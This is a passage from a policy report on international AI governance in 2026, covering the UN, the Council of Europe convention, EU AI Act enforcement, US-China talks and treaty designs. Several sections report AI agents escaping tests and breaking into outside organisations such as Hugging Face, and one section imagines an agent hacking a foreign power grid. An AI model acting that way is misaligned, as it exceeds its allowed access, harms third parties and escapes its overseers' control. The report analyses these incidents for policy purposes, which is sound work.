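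Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded for the United States. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure. In February, American diplomats had told the UN to leave AI alone and concentrate on missions such as peace and security. The United States still objected when France brought AI to the UN body responsible for peace and security, so its main concern seems to be international control of AI by any part of the UN.

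China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against "digital hegemony", according to the translation in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language account adds that Fu wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with more say for developing countries, and opposed exclusive groups that force states to choose sides. Fu also defended each country's right to choose its own AI products. At another Council debate on 24 November, Fu criticised "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting up technological barriers, according to People's Daily Online's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). The criticism was probably aimed at American export controls, among other things.

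Both governments talked about sharing AI's benefits, but with different groups. Kratsios wanted America's "allies and partners" to share in them (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*), while Fu spoke of all humanity. Fu's version appears much more generous and comes close to the moral claim that everyone is owed a share. However, Fu's practical suggestions were open-source cooperation, a greater voice for developing countries and membership of WAICO, none of which would entitle an individual to anything.

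The United States opposes global governance of AI, and Russia's delegate said that states should decide on controls at the national level. These positions leave little room for a strong Security Council resolution, which needs nine votes and no veto. Britain seems to have concluded this already, as its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to pursue a single set of global safety standards through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair next year.

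A narrower measure is more plausible. In 2004 the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that prohibit non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Amodei's proposal on biological weapons would fit that precedent well, and it would let the United States support a specific prohibition without accepting a new institution to govern AI.

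### What the second Dialogue has to deliver

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3–4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea. Their task is harder than that of their predecessors, who could write a summary on their own authority. The new co-chairs must hold negotiations in which governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The resulting text will go to the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

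The "common understanding" will not be a treaty, and Resolution 79/325 does not define the term. At its weakest, the text could repeat the four areas of convergence from Geneva. A more useful text would set out something others could apply, such as what counts as a serious AI incident or what information a government should pass on after one. Child safety is another likely subject, since the first co-chairs gave it particular attention.

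Companies, researchers and campaigners can contribute, but governments will agree on the text. It could put more emphasis on capacity-building and less on safety, because the groups that ranked safety first will not take part in the negotiations.

The bodies' future also depends on the September review, where the Assembly may decide whether to continue their terms of reference. Experts at a July meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the panel has a three-year remit, while the Dialogue is currently mandated to meet only once more. The co-chairs therefore have a reason to avoid a public failure in May and may be tempted to settle for a weak text that everyone can sign. They will also work with a new Secretary-General, because Guterres is stepping down after ten years.

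### Does including everyone weaken what the UN can agree?

This record lends some support to the Center on International Cooperation's claim that inclusiveness brings legitimacy but makes agreement harder. Negotiators left out military AI, confined the panel to non-prescriptive reports and produced four points of convergence that few could dispute. Time is also a constraint, since five-minute speeches from each of 163 delegations would take more than thirteen hours of a two-day meeting.

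Smaller groups have not done much better. The G7, with seven member countries, has a voluntary code. The September meeting of the fifteen-member Security Council exposed the same disagreement between the United States and China as the General Assembly's debates. The two governments have gone little further when negotiating alone, apart from a narrow deal on AI incidents. This suggests that the number of countries involved is not the main obstacle to agreement on frontier AI.

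Large groups of countries can also reach firm agreements when the subject is narrow enough, as they did with the nuclear-accident convention after Chernobyl. The parties agreed on what they were reporting, and the convention did not require them to give up nuclear power.

The General Assembly does not need unanimity. It appointed the Scientific Panel over American opposition and could in principle adopt a resolution on frontier AI the same way. But a majority vote cannot make American companies stop training a model. Because so much of the world's computing power is American, the United States can in effect veto limits on frontier AI, whatever the voting rules are.

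The claim about legitimacy is stronger, although the consultations before Geneva gave some reason to doubt that people share their governments' priorities. The UN's universal membership is most useful for deciding on things everyone needs, such as access, common definitions and warnings about accidents. Limits on the most capable models depend more on the consent of the two countries that build most of them than on the votes of the other 191 members.

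## Which international rules on AI are legally binding?

The only treaty that sets general rules for AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is not yet in force. The strongest cross-border rules today are in the European Union's AI Act, which binds American and Chinese companies that sell their models in Europe, although their governments never agreed to it.

### What the Council of Europe's convention requires

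The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024), opened for signature in Vilnius, requires states to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A state whose laws already do this does not need to pass new ones. The convention's explanatory report describes the aim as making public and private activities comply with commitments the parties already have.

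The duties are most specific where AI affects a decision about a person. If a welfare office uses AI to reject claims, for example, the state must have measures that give rejected claimants enough information to contest the decision and a way to complain to an authority. The state must also try to ensure, where appropriate, that people talking to a chatbot know it is not human.

Article 16 comes closest to dealing with frontier AI. Each state must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures include keeping records and, "where appropriate", testing systems before their first use. A state must also assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but it complies even if it decides that none do. The convention sets no limit on a model's capabilities or training compute.

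The convention sets stricter rules for governments than for companies. A state must apply it to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, the state must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. Norway and the EU have said they will apply the convention's obligations to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. Because private firms build most frontier models, these declarations will largely determine how the convention applies to frontier AI.

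Three exemptions narrow the duties further:

- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- It does not cover research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

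One duty still applies despite the research exemption. States must, "as appropriate", share information about AI that may significantly affect human rights or democracy, including risks that have arisen in research or in the private sector. This is the closest the convention comes to the hypothetical 72-hour rule, but it sets no deadline and lets each state judge what is appropriate.

A Conference of the Parties, made up of the states' representatives, would follow up on how states carry out the convention. Each state must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can recommend how to interpret the convention and help settle disputes, but it cannot inspect a laboratory or fine anyone. States in a dispute must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so one state cannot take another to court under the convention without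 the other's agreement. Each state must set up or designate independent bodies at home to handle routine oversight.

### Who has signed and ratified it

Albania became the 21st signatory of the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the signatories as fifteen of the Council's member states, five other countries (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May and was still the only signatory to have done so in late October.

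The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. The convention would then enter into force three to four months later. Even if all four ratified before the end of December 2026, it would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

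The convention could take effect without the United States, which signed in September 2024 under President Biden. American ratification is unlikely because the Trump administration is hostile to global governance of AI. Without it, the convention would not bind the country that produces the most notable models. China has not signed. Because it took no part in the drafting, it could join only after the convention enters into force, by invitation and with the consent of every party.

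### Do the exemptions leave it with any force?

Lawyers have criticised the convention most for its treatment of companies and of national security. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an article on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, argues that the unclear duty on private activity makes the law less predictable, a problem made more serious because companies do so much of the development. SecurityWeek similarly describes private industry as "less restrained" than public authorities.

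Opinio Juris also calls the security provision a "blanket exemption", and notes that it covers all activities concerning national security interests. "Blanket" is slightly too strong, since security agencies must still respect human rights law, which already applied to them. But they are exempt from the requirements the convention adds, such as risk assessments and reports to other states.

Defenders can reply that the convention is a baseline. Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, stresses in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that it must be understood as a treaty negotiated within the Council of Europe, and that this context shaped how it deals with public authorities and companies. According to the preamble, further instruments may supplement the convention. Article 22 lets any party give people wider protection, and the Conference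 of the Parties can consider amendments. States also cannot choose which duties to accept when they ratify, because the convention allows only one reservation, a limited one for federal states.

The Council of Europe has used a protocol to add requirements to a convention before. Its 1981 convention on data protection did not require independent supervisory authorities, and a 2001 protocol added them. A protocol on frontier AI could do the same, binding only the states that chose to join it. Amending the AI convention itself would be harder because every party has to accept an amendment.

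This reply works fairly well for the welfare office, where even the present text would give claimants something to rely on. It is weaker for frontier AI because the exemptions cover unreleased models and security work. A laboratory is likely to discover a dangerous capability before release, and security agencies are among the most likely customers for it.

### How the EU AI Act reaches companies outside Europe

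The AI Act makes compliance a condition of access to the European market. Article 2 applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, which includes this year's amendments). A Californian company with customers in Germany therefore has the same basic duties as Mistral in Paris. Providers from outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there as a contact for the regulator.

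A company can avoid the Act by staying out of Europe. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. Few large developers would want to give up the whole market, but they can delay a release or leave out a feature. A model sold only elsewhere could still harm Europeans, for example if criminals used it to attack a European hospital.

#### What it asks of the most capable models

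All providers of general-purpose models must document certain information for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, have further duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among its examples of such risks.

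The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it, and the Commission can designate others. Under Article 55, the provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

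Companies can follow the EU's Code of Practice as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, Meta has not signed the code, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements if it sells a model with systemic risk in Europe.

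#### What happens when a company breaks the rules

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could work for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it would do much less about a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

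The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. The inquiry covers the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

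Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists research and development before release among the exemptions, and the agents escaped during tests. The Commission could make at least two arguments that the Act still applies. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test in which an agent attacks a real company. Article 55 also requires providers to consider systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. Neither argument would do much to bring a model under the Act if it stays in the laboratory and never goes on sale. The same gap could affect the Council of Europe's convention, because the EU has declared that it will carry out the convention's duties on companies through the AI Act.

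The regulator also has few staff. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety. They can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Whistleblowers can also contact them confidentially, and may be the quickest source of news about unreleased models.

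#### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The EU delayed parts of the Act in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The delay affects "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to screen job applicants or assess credit. Rules for stand-alone systems will apply sixteen months later than planned, according to the National Law Review, and rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply twelve months later. But the EU rolled back nothing already in force, and it added two bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material, according to the Future of Life Institute's guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

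| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and new transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

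The rules for frontier models therefore escaped the delay.

### Why the AI Act is not a treaty

The Act applies in 27 countries, but they did not negotiate and ratify it as they would a treaty. Member states gave the EU the power to make laws when they joined, so an EU regulation applies directly to companies, even in a state whose government voted against it. The EU could also change the Act's timetable in July without asking the United States or China.

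This makes the Act quicker to adopt and easier to enforce than a treaty, but the Act places no duty on foreign governments. For example, the EU cannot require the American government to share what it knows about a model sold only in the United States. An incident treaty could require this if the United States ratified it.

A treaty can also be binding without placing any obligations on developers. A treaty that founds an organisation, such as WAICO, typically obliges members to follow the organisation's rules and contribute to its costs. Such a treaty affects companies only if it lets the organisation make rules for members to enforce, or if members choose to write the organisation's recommendations into their own laws. Chinese descriptions of WAICO mention no power over developers.

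A treaty can create an inspection agency without imposing a general duty on states to admit its inspectors. The 1956 statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency allowed the agency to carry out inspections, but most states accepted that duty only later, through the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agreements that followed from it.

### Who would be in breach?

Suppose that tomorrow an American company finishes training a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It has not released the model or told anyone outside the company about it.

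| Instrument | Who would be in breach? | Who would find out? | What would follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, OECD principles and UN texts | Nobody | Nobody has the job of checking | Criticism, if the news got out |
| Companies' Seoul commitments | The company would break a promise, but no law, if it carried on after crossing its own threshold | The company, and outsiders if it published its results | Bad publicity |
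| White House accord | Nobody in law, though the company might break a promise | Outside evaluators, if the company let them in | Political pressure |
| WAICO agreement | Nobody | No known inspectors | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention today | Nobody, as it is not in force | Nobody has the job yet | Nothing |
| The same convention, if it were in force and the United States had ratified it | Possibly the United States, if it had no adequate measures for such risks, but not the company | An American oversight body, and later the other parties through reports | Recommendations and negotiation |
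| EU AI Act, if the company never offers the model in the EU | Probably nobody | The AI Office might hear from a whistleblower | Probably nothing |
| EU AI Act, if the company sells the model in the EU | The company, if it failed to evaluate the model, reduce its risks or report serious incidents | The AI Office, through company documents, its own tests or a whistleblower | A fine, restrictions or a recall |

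Only the last row of the table contains a penalty for breach. The other entries are "nobody", a broken promise or a qualified "possibly". The penalty in the last row is not for training the model, and a company that had evaluated the model carefully and put strong safeguards in place could sell it lawfully.

The company might still be breaking American federal or state law while the model was in the laboratory. Other governments would then depend on American authorities to discover the problem, act on it and tell them about it. No AI agreement in force obliges the United States to do any of these things.

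## Why have the United States and China gone no further than talks?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and AI came up each time. They agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI and warn each other about incidents, and reportedly agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these agreements limits the models that American or Chinese companies can build.

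### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, as it had earlier climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised discussion of AI's risks.

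That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of checking compliance, and neither government had to give up a weapon or a model to make it.

More than two years passed after Geneva without another official dialogue on AI, Tsinghua University scholar Xiao writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks, but their officials described the plan differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, Malay Mail (2026) reported. The Chinese foreign ministry announced only that the governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*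 (2026).

The United States and China held the first round of AI talks in September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) had reported that Bessent would lead the American side. Including AI in the trade talks got it the attention of senior officials, but also put AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs.

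Later that month, at the Washington summit, the leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up an incident channel, a line through which either government can warn the other about a serious AI event. They issued separate statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The texts are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where China wrote "AI". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The difference will matter when someone has to decide which systems the channel covers.

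#### Did the November dialogue meet?

China's statement said the next round would take place in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent listed three subjects for the talks: how to test advanced models before release, how to keep human judgment in command, and the incident channel (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two sides had spoken at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). On 24 November, the caption on a commentary by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still gave November as the date of the next round.

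As of early December, neither government seems to have announced that the round took place. Officials may have met without publicity, but they have not published any result.

#### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

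The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the agreement from the interview. In one, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the others, the requirement applies only to "major military actions" or to launching a "major military operation". A drone that picks out and destroys a single truck on its own would violate the first version but probably not the other two.

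EconoTimes noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. The evidence for the understanding is therefore largely Bessent's description of it. The understanding could become important if the two militaries write it into their rules, but for now a commander could not use it to decide what a weapon may do.

### What would happen after an alert?

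Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and breaks into a Chinese power company's computers. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers and have to guess whether it was an accident or an attack. Researchers in both countries worry about this. Christopher LaRoche, whose Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article appears in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), warned that a government could misread a technical event as an attack. A text from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy gives much the same warning about cyber incidents involving AI.

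A quick warning from Washington could prevent the mistake, but the governments have not published most of what officials would need to know. They have not said how serious an incident must be before one side alerts the other. An agent that reaches a power grid presumably qualifies, but it is unclear whether one that the company caught while it was escaping would. They also have not said who would staff the channel. Treasury officials have led the American side of the talks, but they are not an obvious choice to handle a cyberattack in the middle of the night.

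They also haven't said what should happen after an alert. The Chinese government might want the company's logs, proof that someone had shut the agent down, or a promise of compensation. The American government might want China to hold off on retaliating while engineers investigate. Without an agreed procedure, an alert could make things worse if Chinese officials took it as an admission of responsibility.

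China also wants to address some of these gaps. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an October post from a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said that the November talks should define a "major risk" and settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. The post also called for rules for dealing with a government that fails to report. Such rules would amount to a penalty for breach and go well beyond anything the leaders announced in Washington.

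Journalists have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, whose history suggests that the details can be worked out later. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other of accidental or unexplained incidents that might lead to a nuclear explosion. However, neither they nor the drafters of the convention after Chernobyl had to define anything as vague as an AI incident.

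### Why two cautious governments might still race

Even if both governments took the risks seriously, each might hesitate to slow its own companies. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why. Suppose each government can either restrain its companies, by holding back the most dangerous models until testers are satisfied, or let them race. The scores below are invented, and higher scores are better for the country. The American score comes first in each pair.

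| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **The United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

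This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a government certain that its rival would hold back would still gain by racing. The scores have to change, for example through a penalty of more than 1 point for any country that races.

#### Adding the cost of accidents

The first table ignores accidents. Suppose that racing causes accidents that cost each country 1.5 points, whichever of them raced.

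| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States restrains** | 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| **The United States races** | 2.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Racing against a restrained rival now brings 2.5, less than the 3 from joint restraint, so neither government has a reason to race if it expects the other to hold back. But if China races, the United States still does better by racing (0.5) than by holding back (−0.5), because its own restraint would not prevent the accidents. Joint restraint and a race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each government expects of the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

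The required level of trust is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the probability, in the American government's view, that China will restrain:

- Restraint has an expected score of 3*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*), or 3.5*p* − 0.5.
- Racing has an expected score of 2.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 0.5.

Restraint is the better choice only if *p*, the probability that the rival also shows restraint, is greater than two-thirds. A government that thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as not is therefore still better off racing, even though it would prefer that both show restraint.

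More generally, if each country loses *c* points from accidents, restraint is better when *p* is greater than 1/*c*. A government that puts the loss at 4 needs slightly more than 25% confidence in its rival. One that puts it at 1 or less will race however much it trusts the other side. Two governments with the same information about each other can therefore disagree about restraint because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

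Official language may also matter. Xiao argues that talk of an "AI race" creates incentives against safety and increases mistrust, according to a summary by aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety. In the model's terms, a minister who keeps promising to win the race lowers the other government's estimate of *p*.

#### What the model leaves out

In the model, each government chooses only once, while real governments can hold back a little, watch what happens and respond. Repeated choices usually make cooperation easier, because each side can punish cheating in the next round. They help less if one side expects an early lead to become permanent, because later rounds may not matter.

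It also treats each country as a single decision-maker. But companies within each country compete with one another, so a government that wanted restraint would first have to impose it on its own industry. Even if both governments succeeded, developers in other countries could continue.

The fixed accident cost is another simplification, because two racing countries might cause more accidents than one. If the second racer added more than 1 point to the cost, a government would do better to slow down even if its rival kept racing.

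Finally, the tables contain no scores for the other 191 UN members. An accident that mainly hurt people in Kenya would barely affect the calculation, even though both governments say they want AI to benefit far more people than their own citizens.

### Chip controls and the American lead

The two countries score equally in the tables, but the United States has a clear lead in computing power and uses export controls to protect it. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the most advanced AI chip Chinese buyers can get, and they need a licence for it. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules. According to AsiaOne, the new restrictions also cover chips in foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

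The US chip controls apply whether or not China restrains its own laboratories, so they give China no reason to do so. Chinese leaders may also suspect that a limit on frontier AI would keep China in second place. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators argue more controls will only push the country's firms toward self-sufficiency. Bessent has noticed few Chinese orders for the H200 but thinks China's own chipmakers are probably many years behind.

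American officials can answer that chip controls, unlike a promise from Beijing, do not depend on trust. Even if China raced in secret, the controls would leave it with less computing power. Bessent also argues that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says people are using in cyberattacks.

The United States could offer to relax some of the controls in return for Chinese restraint that it could verify. That would mean giving up part of its lead, and the November rules tightened the controls instead. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

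The two countries' AI industries may also separate in other ways. Quartz (2026) reported that in July the United States was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most capable models.

Still, chip controls cannot be the whole explanation. The two governments reached the nuclear understanding in 2024 and agreed on the incident channel in 2026 while the controls were in place. The controls seem to obstruct limits on frontier AI much more than they obstruct agreements about accidents.

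It is harder to judge how the American lead in AI affects the talks. In May, Bessent said the United States could hold them because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Chinese state media said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its advantage, Asia Times reported. Each side can therefore present the talks at home as a sign of strength. That makes them easier to begin, but a government that believes it is winning has less reason to accept a limit.

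### Military value and inspection

Frontier models could help armed forces plan operations, write software and attack an enemy's networks, which gives both countries more reason to race. Because the same model can have civilian uses, a limit on dangerous military systems could also restrict commercial ones.

The United States and China clearly can discuss military danger when neither has to give up an advantage. The most specific restrictions they have discussed are on nuclear decisions and perhaps on major military operations, probably because these rules concern who gives an order, not how capable a system may be. A general can keep a human in charge of a launch and still buy the best model available. At the Washington summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to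 set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Inspection would require more of both governments, because outsiders checking a limit on training might need to learn where a country's chips are, what they are used for and how its laboratories protect their models. Both governments would regard some of that as secret. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, suggested starting by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could hinder progress even then.

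Distrust of inspectors probably discourages both governments from proposing strict limits. But they would need a rule before they could argue about how to inspect compliance with it, and the public record of the 2026 talks doesn't show that they have reached that point.

### Politics and bureaucracy

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that approval from the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and reconcile the departments responsible for trade and security. American administrations also replace many senior officials every four years, so those who learn how to run a dialogue may soon leave.

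This explanation fits the incident channel well. The leaders approved the channel in September, and in November Bessent still said the two countries were establishing the dialogue (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*). It does much less to explain why there are no limits on frontier AI, because officials had no agreement on limits to carry out.

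American politics is another obstacle. A formal treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate. After his party's losses in the midterm elections, Trump also has reason to prefer agreements that benefit voters quickly, and Chen thinks a farm deal could help him in agricultural states. It would be harder to win voters over with a Chinese promise to report AI accidents, because the promise would be most useful if the public never noticed the accident.

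Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that California could try out cooperation with China before the federal government did. California cannot make a treaty with China, but it can regulate the many leading AI developers based in the state, and its officials could compare safety rules with their Chinese counterparts.

### Do the two governments want the same thing?

The governments also disagree about whether international rules are necessary. Trump said in September that he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and described the Department of Justice as the main guardrail (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Xi has called for shared governance rules and technical standards. The two countries' statements at the UN Security Council in September showed the same disagreement.

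The two governments are closer on specific dangers than on who should make the rules. Bessent wants to discuss testing before release and human control, and Xi also wants human control. At an unofficial dialogue in October 2025, participants from both countries agreed that AI was central to future competitiveness and posed risks that no country could handle alone, according to NCUSCR (2026), an American non-profit that works on relations with China. China favours broad international bodies for making the rules, while the Trump administration prefers American law and direct talks.

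The best American argument against a global limit is that a country with a secure lead can find dangers first and delay a release without falling behind. If the United States accepted a limit and China secretly broke it, the United States would have given up that lead for a promise China didn't keep. The argument depends on American companies using the lead to slow down, and this year's record is not encouraging, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI, a company near the front of the race.

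China's best argument is that accidents cross borders regardless of which country is ahead. Several of the best-known incidents of 2026 involved American models, so China has a legitimate interest in warnings and safeguards. It can also reasonably ask why it should restrain its companies while chip controls still hurt them. But the published Chinese accounts of the three summits contain no offer to limit China's own models or let outsiders examine its laboratories, and without such an offer, calls for coordination commit China to little.

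The disagreement over rules and the American lead are probably the main reasons there is no limit on frontier AI. Washington does not currently want one, and Beijing has not offered terms that would show whether it wants one. Distrust would become the main obstacle only if both governments decided that the danger justified restraint.

A smaller agreement may be possible sooner. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could settle what counts as a reportable incident. That agreement would not require either country to slow its companies, admit inspectors or give up chips.

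## What would a binding agreement contain, and could compliance be checked?

A binding agreement on frontier AI would have to settle what states must do, when those duties apply, who checks compliance, what happens to a state that cheats, and how members treat countries that stay out. Most proposals take one of four approaches, which are to ban specific systems and activities, cap training, create an international inspectorate, or put the most advanced work in one shared laboratory. Negotiators could combine these approaches, and a training cap would need inspectors in any case.

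### Four designs for a treaty

In September 2025 Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, and to enforce those limits. More than 200 prominent people signed it, but with a few weeks left before the deadline, governments have adopted no such agreement. The call gave examples and left the final list to governments. Chinese and Western scientists had been more specific at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, saying, for instance, that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, or carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own.

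Red lines appeal to governments because they leave most AI development unrestricted. But developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July arguably crossed the Beijing scientists' red line on cyberattacks, but a treaty containing that line would not have helped OpenAI predict which model would cross it.

A cap on training avoids this problem, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that fears superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, has published a full draft treaty with such a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, require approval and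 monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and allow smaller ones without restriction.

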